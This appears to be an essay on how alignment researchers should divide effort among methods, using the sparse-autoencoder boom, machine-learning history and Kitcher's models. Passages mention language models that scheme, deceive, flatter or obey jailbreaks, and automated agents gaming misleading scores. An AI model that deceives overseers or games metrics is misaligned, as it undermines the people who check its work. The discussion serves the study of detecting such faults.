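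Nobody could have picked out this winner from the audit, because it did slightly worse than the 2006 loss on birds and cars and slightly better on products. It became important later largely because of uses the audit didn't cover. A fair comparison can show that a variant adds little on today's tasks without showing how useful it will be for later ones.

Neural architecture search hasn't replaced human designers, which was its original promise. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) say that the methods have become much more efficient but still need an expert to lay out the possible designs for each new task, a job they give to a language model. Architecture search does better at fitting an existing model within limits on speed and memory. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) describes a language model slimmed down this way. Its developers scored alternative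 versions of each layer and had a program choose one per layer within those limits. The alternatives were mainly layers pruned to different degrees, so the model relies on both pruning and architecture search, two of the four audited methods.

Pruning has done well even though its literature was a mess. *Small LLMs* (2026) reports that a pruned large model is a better starting point for a small one than random weights, given the same amount of training text, though the advantage shrinks as pruning removes more of the model. Researchers also keep proposing variants. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) adds another and finds that most existing methods break down when removing a very large share of the weights.

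### A burst that lasted and a method that had to wait

Attention started in 2014 as an addition to translation networks. For each word it writes, the network computes how much weight to give each word of the original sentence. Researchers soon added attention to networks for many other tasks. In 2017 a group at Google published the transformer, which kept attention and dropped the part that made earlier networks process a sentence one word at a time. It scored 28.4 on a standard test of English–German translation, more than two points above the best previous systems, and took much less computation to train. Nearly all of today's large language models are based on it.

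A boom can produce the most important method in its field and still include a lot of work that adds little. Dismissing attention as a passing fashion in 2016 would have been a serious mistake. A rule of dropping methods that lose fair comparisons would have kept it, because it had beaten good baselines from the beginning. During the transformer boom that followed, researchers proposed many modifications. When Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google rebuilt many of them in one shared codebase in 2021, they found that most did not meaningfully improve performance.

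The history of neural networks is a better argument for patience. By 1986 researchers had a practical way to train networks with several layers, and in the 1990s banks used such networks to read cheques. But on many other tasks, methods such as support vector machines did as well or better and had a clearer theory, and by the early 2000s neural networks were out of fashion. A few laboratories, including Geoffrey Hinton's in Toronto, kept working on them. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Most of their methods were old, and the main changes were 1.2 million labelled training images and graphics processors fast enough to train a network on them.

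The researchers who left neural networks weren't simply wrong, because rival methods did better on many tasks with the data and computers of the time. Even a thousand more people working on neural networks in 1998 couldn't have run the 2012 experiment. The field needed some people to keep the skills alive and try again when conditions changed, and a few laboratories were enough. So the case is evidence against everyone leaving a method, but it doesn't support keeping a large number of researchers on it.

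Anyone who cites this history to defend SAEs should be able to say what SAEs lack. Neural networks had lacked data and computing power. More of either is unlikely to rescue SAEs, because Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had already trained them on an enormous scale by the end of 2024. Better training objectives might, but they can't be bought the way computing power can.

### Is machine learning a fair comparison?

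Mainstream machine learning is quite a good comparison for how crowds of researchers distort results. Alignment researchers who work on neural networks use much the same software as other machine-learning researchers, publish at the same conferences and get credit for similar things. If anything, the problem should be worse in alignment, because nobody has a test collection for whether a tool would notice deception in a system that doesn't exist yet. Metric learning researchers misled themselves for years even with three standard test collections and a clear definition of success.

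Judged by dates, alignment researchers compare well. The audit of GANs came about 41 months after the first GAN paper, and the audit of architecture search about 27 months after the paper that set off its boom. The first unfavourable comparisons of SAEs with simpler methods came after about 16 months. But these intervals aren't quite comparable. People didn't need an audit to see whether a GAN produced good pictures, and researchers couldn't audit variants until they had developed some. SAEs needed a comparison sooner because their usefulness was harder to see.

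Mainstream machine learning can also spare people for audits more easily because it is a larger field. The four audits had between two and five authors each. Five people are a small fraction of the thousands who work on machine learning, but they would have been 5–10% of everyone working on SAEs at the peak. However, people in a small field can hear about bad results within days, whereas Musgrave and colleagues found machine learning papers still repeating faulty scores from 2016.

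The comparison is much weaker on what happens to abandoned methods. Machine learning has customers, which gives companies a reason to revive useful methods. Pruning makes models cheaper to run, and a business that sells search will pay for a better loss function. Some alignment methods also have customers, such as RLHF and probes that detect misuse. A method for finding hidden goals in future models has far fewer, so a good one could stay neglected for longer. Recovering from leaving a method early is therefore probably harder in alignment than the history of machine learning suggests.

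Alignment may also have a deadline, if dangerous systems could arrive within a few years. Neural networks had to wait 26 years for vindication, from 1986 to 2012. If an out-of-fashion method had a 4% chance of revival each year, its chance would be about 65% over 26 years but only 18% over five. A field with five years left should therefore put much less weight on stories of eventual vindication. Lost time also matters more to such a field, since two years spent on variants that perform equally well would be two-fifths of the time it has left.

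### How the choice of cases decides the answer

Critics of method booms can cite GAN losses, metric learning and architecture search, while defenders can cite transformers. Both choose their examples knowing how things turned out, which invites the same hindsight bias as judging single bets. Audits aren't a neutral source of cases either. Musgrave and colleagues list earlier audits in image classification, information retrieval and recommender systems, among other fields, but people audit a field when they suspect hype, not when a method is obviously transforming it.

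The choice of examples can greatly change the conclusion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that of 100 bursts, 5 changed the field, 35 left a useful tool for particular jobs and 60 left almost nothing. A writer who discusses the ten best-known bursts might pick all five great successes and five notorious failures, and conclude that half of all bursts transform their field, when the true rate is 5%. Another who relies on ten audits might find no great successes.

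The answer also depends on the comparison class. Compared with all new methods in machine learning, SAEs look like a normal case of too many variants. Compared with earlier tools for explaining neural networks, they look like a repeat of an earlier problem. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's answer, were popular in the 2010s. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues reported that some widely used kinds highlighted much the same pixels even after the researchers had replaced many of the network's weights with random numbers. SAEs turned out to have a similar problem with random networks. Earlier explanation tools are the closer comparison, and they make SAEs look worse, but there are far fewer of them to compare.

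A fairer method would be to choose the cases from records made at the time, before looking at how they ended:

1. List every topic whose share of papers at the main machine-learning conferences at least tripled within two years, over some fixed period such as 2010 to 2020.
2. Draw 30 of them at random.
3. Judge each one at the same age, say five years after its peak.
4. Apply tests written down in advance, such as whether the method beats a well-tuned older one and whether people use it in research on other subjects.

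Two of the audits did something like this within a single field. Li and Talwalkar tried to reproduce the new search methods published at three leading conferences since 2018, and found that none of the 12 papers supplied everything needed to do so exactly. Blalock and colleagues started with popular papers, then searched conference proceedings and followed each paper's comparisons to other papers until they found no new ones, so their collection included obscure papers as well as famous ones. Comparing whole booms would require choosing topics as carefully as these audits chose papers.

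A sample of rising topics would miss neural networks in 2005, when they were out of fashion. A study of persistence with unfashionable methods would therefore also need a sample of topics whose share of research had fallen sharply. That sample would show how many methods stayed unfashionable for good reason, which the story of Hinton's laboratory can't show.

Even a well-drawn sample of 30 bursts would give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If 6 of them produced something lasting, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 37%. The assessors also couldn't tell from the success rate whether the last few hundred people to join each burst contributed anything. For that, they would have to record when the lasting results appeared and how many people were already working on the topic by then.

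## How should the effort have been divided?

A field should keep adding people to a method until the next person would do more good elsewhere. By this rule, work on SAEs should have started with a small team and an early comparison with simpler methods, then expanded greatly only if SAEs did well. Instead, most people joined before the comparison was made. The rule is hard to apply because nobody runs alignment research as a whole, and newcomers get credit and jobs for working on popular methods.

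### Twenty researchers and two methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to work out the structure of an important molecule. They all agree that X-ray photographs are more likely to reveal it than guesswork with toy models, so they all use X-rays. Each chemist chooses reasonably, but together they rely on a single method, and for this molecule only the toy models could have worked. Kitcher concludes that it can be rational to work on an idea one considers inferior, as long as enough others are working on the better one. In 2024, a researcher who thought SAEs more promising than probes could still have done more good by working on probes.

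Suppose twenty researchers choose between two methods, of which at most one works. With n people working on it, the first method has a 0.4(1 − e^(−0.2n)) chance of success, and the second has a 0.2(1 − e^(−0.2n)) chance. Each person added to the first method closes about 18% of the remaining gap between its chance of success and its upper limit of 40%.

| People on the first method | People on the second | Chance that the field succeeds |
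|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.52 |

The twentieth person on the first method adds 0.16 percentage points. She would add 3.6 points, about 22 times as much, by starting work on the second method instead. Putting everyone on the first method leaves the field 13 points below the best split. Moving four people off it recovers ten of those points, and the exact split matters little after that.

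For N people, Kitcher's formula for the best number on the first method is

n = N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/(2k)

where p₁ and p₂ are the highest chances the two methods can reach and k measures how quickly people improve those chances. Here it gives 10 + 1.7 = 11.7, an even split with a small correction for the better method. Putting everyone on the first method would be right only if it were roughly 50 times as promising as the second. If the methods could both work, independently of each other, the 12/8 split would give 0.47, still well above 0.39.

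Concentrating effort can make sense when a method achieves little until many people work on it, a case Kitcher also considers. If each method needs all twenty people to reach its full chance of success, then under his formula dividing the group lowers the overall chance from 0.40 with everyone on the first method to 0.38 with a 16/4 split and 0.33 with a 12/8 split. SAE research doesn't seem to have been like this, at least after somebody had released good SAEs. The main tests had three to eight authors each, and most applications needed only a small team.

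At the peak, perhaps a third of the people in mechanistic interpretability and a twentieth of those in technical safety research worked on SAEs. If the twenty researchers had four methods to choose from, and one was twice as promising as each of the others, the best split would put about eight people, or 38%, on the most promising method. A third of a subfield is therefore not obviously too much for its leading method. Critics have a better case against how those people spent their time, since so many of them were designing SAE variants and judging them by the same scores.

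### Rivals for a prize

Kitcher also imagines chemists who care only about winning a prize for the discovery. If everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win, each person's chance of winning is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. In the twenty-person example, the group settles into a split of 15 and 5 between the two methods, because anyone who switched would then have worse odds. This gives the group a 0.51 chance of success, almost as good as the best split. The selfish chemists do much better than the high-minded ones who all chose the most promising method.

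Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit and a close runner-up gets none. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens argues that this rule helps to allocate researchers efficiently when a second success would bring society little extra benefit. His *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) examines how the system can fail and leave far too many people on one research programme.

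This can fail when researchers are rewarded before anyone knows whether their method works. In 2024, a researcher could publish a new SAE design, collect citations and get a job because of it. If all twenty researchers in the example earned the same credit for a paper on the popular method, whether or not the method worked, none of them would gain by switching to another one.

*Academic Bubbles* (Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero, 2026) models this problem. In the model, researchers earn citations for working on an active topic, even if it turns out to be unimportant. When citations matter enough for their careers, they keep working on a promising topic even after bad news about it. The paper tests some of the model's predictions on 857,025 papers about human genes. Papers on the less-studied half of the genes received 0.2 fewer citations a year than the rest, against an average of 2.85, after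 adjustment for the number of diseases linked to each gene. Senior scientists and those employed directly by the US National Institutes of Health, who presumably worry less about citations, chose less crowded genes.

This is only indirect evidence about alignment, where many researchers work for companies and write blog posts instead of journal papers. The model also gives one argument for bubbles. If research takes a lot of effort and only eventual success is rewarded, too few people may take part, so it can be best to reward work on poor topics as well.

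Credit for being first also creates a problem for testing. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, argues that the priority rule systematically discourages replication, and that the case for the rule assumes findings are replicable. Comparing a method with a baseline can also look like checking someone else's work, though it isn't replication. The first groups to report that SAEs performed worse than simple methods got plenty of attention. A group that repeated the comparison on another model could expect much less, even though its result might have been nearly as useful.

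### A staged plan for SAEs

A field can start with a few people on a method and add more as evidence arrives. In October 2023, alignment researchers could have used a plan like the one below. The staffing numbers are only illustrative.

| Stage | People | What they would find out or do | When it actually happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 for six months | Whether SAEs recover known directions from artificial data, score higher on trained networks than on random ones, and match linear probes on a dozen tasks | Results came out between January 2025 and February 2026 |
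| 2 | 20 for six months | Whether SAEs beat simple methods on a capable model, at one task of detecting something known and one of discovering something unknown | Results came out in March 2025 |
| 3 | 50 for eighteen months | Better designs, more models and more applications | Much of this work took place in 2024 |

So the field did much of the third stage before it had results from the first two. Some of the overlap was reasonable because the second stage needed good SAEs, but eight people could have built enough of them for the first stage.

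Without the discovery task, the second stage would have cut the work back before anyone found the best use of SAEs. Including it didn't require hindsight, since SAEs were meant from the start to find concepts that nobody had labelled.

To see what such a plan saves, suppose the method has a 20% chance of working. A method that works passes each of the two tests 90% of the time, while one that doesn't passes the first 30% of the time and the second 10%. The three stages take 4, 10 and 75 researcher-years. A method that doesn't work then uses on average

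4 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.03 × 75 ≈ 9 researcher-years

instead of the 75 it would use if everyone joined at once. Averaged over methods that work and methods that don't, the plan uses about 22 researcher-years and saves about 53.

However, testing in stages also rejects 19% of the methods that work and delays the others by a year. If the delay did no harm, going straight to full scale would be better only if a working method were worth more than about 1,400 researcher-years. If the delay removed a fifth of the method's value, the threshold would be about 750, which is roughly a year's work for everyone in technical safety research, by the lowest estimate of the field's size. Someone who expected SAEs to make any model's thoughts readable could sincerely have valued success above that threshold and would then have been right to skip the stages, unlike someone who expected a useful tool for discovery.

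### Google DeepMind's working rules

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team described how it now runs its projects. Each project starts with a goal the team calls a North Star, such as finding evidence that a model is scheming, and a proxy task for measuring progress toward it. The researchers try the simplest methods first. They spend a few days on prompts, steering and probes, read the model's written reasoning, and develop something more complicated only if these don't work.

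Researchers can instead follow their curiosity, but for a period fixed in advance. The team itself aims for a good signal within about two weeks. When the time is up, the researchers look for a proxy task on which their insights make a difference, ideally after talking to someone outside the project. If they find none, the team advises at most one extension, also with a deadline. The period can be longer for slower kinds of research, and researchers who give up on one approach can still work on the same problem.

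The team calls this an explore-exploit question. Someone who persists with a difficult idea for months may eventually succeed or may waste the time, and the hard part is "figuring out which ideas are the great ones".

Under these rules, researchers interested in SAEs would have tried linear probes within days. The rules don't spread researchers across different methods, though, because ten groups could follow them and all choose the same one. The team's advice to look for less explored subjects helps a little. The team says it is much easier to have a large impact by studying reasoning models than by studying SAEs, but if everyone acted on this, reasoning models would become the crowded subject.

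Not every successful group works this way. Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic follows its curiosity until it understands some odd behaviour, and uses objective tasks mainly to confirm the result. Google DeepMind's team considers Lindsey's team unusually successful at exploration but expects few readers could copy it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more fundamentally that researchers must to some extent choose between understanding a model and improving a metric. A tool that answers questions about activations may be useful even if it gives false accounts of what the model is thinking. A team could therefore pass every two-week check with increasingly good detectors and still not know why any of them worked.

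### Breakthroughs that would fail an early check

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a comment on the team's essay that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the effects of their theories. He thinks that reasoning about impact steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He asks readers to imagine Newton and Darwin considering only plans they expected to work within ten years.

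Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, which Ngo had called "marginalist". He concluded that people who think such work can substantially reduce the risk from AI should lean toward it. Ngo then distinguished engineering from science, and said that engineering might reduce the risk, but only with luck, and that it could also do harm. Interpretability and agent foundations were roughly the only parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. Shah answered that any part of the field might make things worse, but that incremental work reduces risk substantially on average.

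So they disagree more about whether incremental safety work does any good on average than about how discoveries happen. If Ngo is right, the two-week checks will direct people toward the wrong kind of work. His argument still doesn't justify how people worked on SAEs in 2024, when much of the effort went into engineering better scores. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that safety researchers now worry about.

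The team accepts much of this side's case. Its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs, but agree that some people should do it. They expect curiosity-driven work to be over-represented already because researchers enjoy it, though they find it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded.

Whether early checks lose too many great ideas depends on how often those ideas look promising after two weeks. Suppose one idea in a hundred is worth 1,000, the rest are worth nothing, and an idea takes a year to carry out. A researcher who finishes everything she starts produces a value of 10 a year on average. If she instead drops every idea that doesn't look promising after two weeks, she can try more than eleven ideas a year instead of one. If 10% of the great ideas and 5% of the worthless ones look promising by then, she loses nine great ideas in ten,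 but her average still rises from 10 to 11.5. In this example, the check raises her average as long as great ideas pass it more than about 9% of the time.

The check therefore only has to be a little better than chance. But this calculation assumes that the researcher has eleven equally good ideas to try each year. That is reasonable for someone choosing among experiments on language models, but absurd for someone working on a theory of evolution. The calculation also fails if great ideas look worse than ordinary ones at first. A field that wants both kinds of research could apply short checks to most projects and exempt a few people for several years, choosing them for the quality of their reasoning.

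### Who could move people?

Kitcher gives laboratory directors an important role. If a neglected method needs several people before it makes progress, nobody gains by switching to it alone, but a director can move a whole group at once. Google DeepMind's change of plan in March 2025 was such a move. A director can just as easily move a group to a fashionable method, so this power helps only if she looks at what other groups are doing.

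Outside funders had less influence over the SAE boom than one might expect, because much of the money went into company salaries. They could still have paid for the tests. At $200,000 per researcher-year, five people working for six months would have cost $500,000, between 2.5% and 5% of what the boom probably cost each year. Such a grant pays researchers to run a fair comparison whichever method wins, which makes up for some of the credit they would otherwise miss. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, subsidies for collaborative research can also reduce the temptation to cut corners in a race to publish first, and several journals now have policies that protect researchers who have been scooped.

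Mentors probably had the most direct influence on newcomers. Nanda alone takes on about sixteen a year, and a mentor supervising eight people at a time could assign two of them to baselines or to a rival method. Those two would need some assurance that an unfavourable result would count as much as a new design when they applied for jobs.

Training students can also perpetuate a research fashion without anyone intending it. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) simulated 100 laboratories, some cautious and some inclined to risky projects. Students from the laboratories with the most credit were the most likely to found new ones. Risk-taking could spread when its successes earned a lot of credit, but caution spread instead when students couldn't repeat their supervisors' successes. In interpretability, a supervisor can much more easily teach a student to design and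 score another SAE than to notice that everyone is using the wrong score.

An allocation can improve a lot without everyone changing their habits. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) describes another simulation, in which scientists searched for the most significant approaches to a topic. Followers, who were drawn to approaches others had tried, did worse than scientists who ignored one another. Mavericks, who avoided those approaches, did far better than both, and adding some of them to a population made the followers more productive too. Similarly, in the twenty-person example, the first four people to leave the crowd produced most of the improvement. Both results come from idealised models, and real mavericks also have to find funding.

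### If there is little time left

In Kitcher's model, more people should work on the first method if timelines are short, meaning that dangerous AI might arrive within a few years. If halving the time available has the same effect as halving the number of people, then with half the time the best number on the first method rises from 12 of the 20 to 13 or 14. With a quarter of the time it is 17, and with less than about a sixth, everyone should work on the first method. Crowding also does less damage when time is short. With a quarter of the time, putting all twenty on the first method gives a 0.253 chance of success, compared with 0.257 for the best split.

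A deadline changes which method is most promising, so people with short timelines shouldn't necessarily join whichever is already popular. A tool that works on current models keeps most of its value under a short deadline, while one that needs ten years of development loses nearly all of it. Google DeepMind's team uses short timelines as an argument for its practical approach. Someone who expects to have twenty years should give more weight to theory and other slow work. A field that doesn't know which timeline is right should keep some people on slow methods, since those researchers will be hard to replace if there turns out to be time.

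The staged plan also needs adjusting, because two six-month tests take up a fifth of a five-year window. The tests should be shorter, or some people should start building before the results are in. When time is short, it is easier to justify both starting more people early and stopping them promptly.

### Automated researchers

If AI agents can test methods cheaply, researchers can be less selective about which ones to test. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) examined ten faults in language models, including deception, flattery and obeying jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a way to train the fault out of a small model, ran the training for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and tried again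 after seeing the score. A separate program rejected any method that damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents' top-ranked methods beat the untrained model on all ten faults when tested on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in technical safety research spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the people received $150. If all five agents ran for those 6.4 hours, they cost about $130 per fault, not counting the graphics processors.

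Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents in two ways. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy scores, which biases it upward. The agents were also improving training methods for faults that already had benchmarks, so the study doesn't show that they could have decided whether SAEs were worth pursuing.

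Even so, costs this low would change how a field should divide its effort. In the earlier value-of-information example, a method was worth assigning to three researchers if its chance of working was above about 4%. If testing cost a tenth as much, that threshold would fall to about 0.4%, while the efficient number of testers on the original method would only double, as it did when the stakes were ten times higher. Cheap testing is therefore mainly a reason to try many more methods, including unfashionable ones. Extra agents on the same method may add even less than this suggests, because copies of one language model are likely to miss the same things.

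Agents can also optimise a misleading score faster than people can. Given the SAE scores of 2024 to improve, they would presumably have raised them within days without making it any clearer how useful SAEs were. Chen and colleagues found that agents given only one benchmark didn't produce a method that generalised, so they used three to five benchmarks for each fault, plus the hidden one. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't change their performance, but people had designed the tests. The researchers suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find.

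This arrangement wouldn't yet help with debate or with recovering the knowledge stored in a model, since nobody has a good benchmark for supervising systems whose work people can't check. If agents take over testing measurable methods, more of the human researchers should work on those problems.
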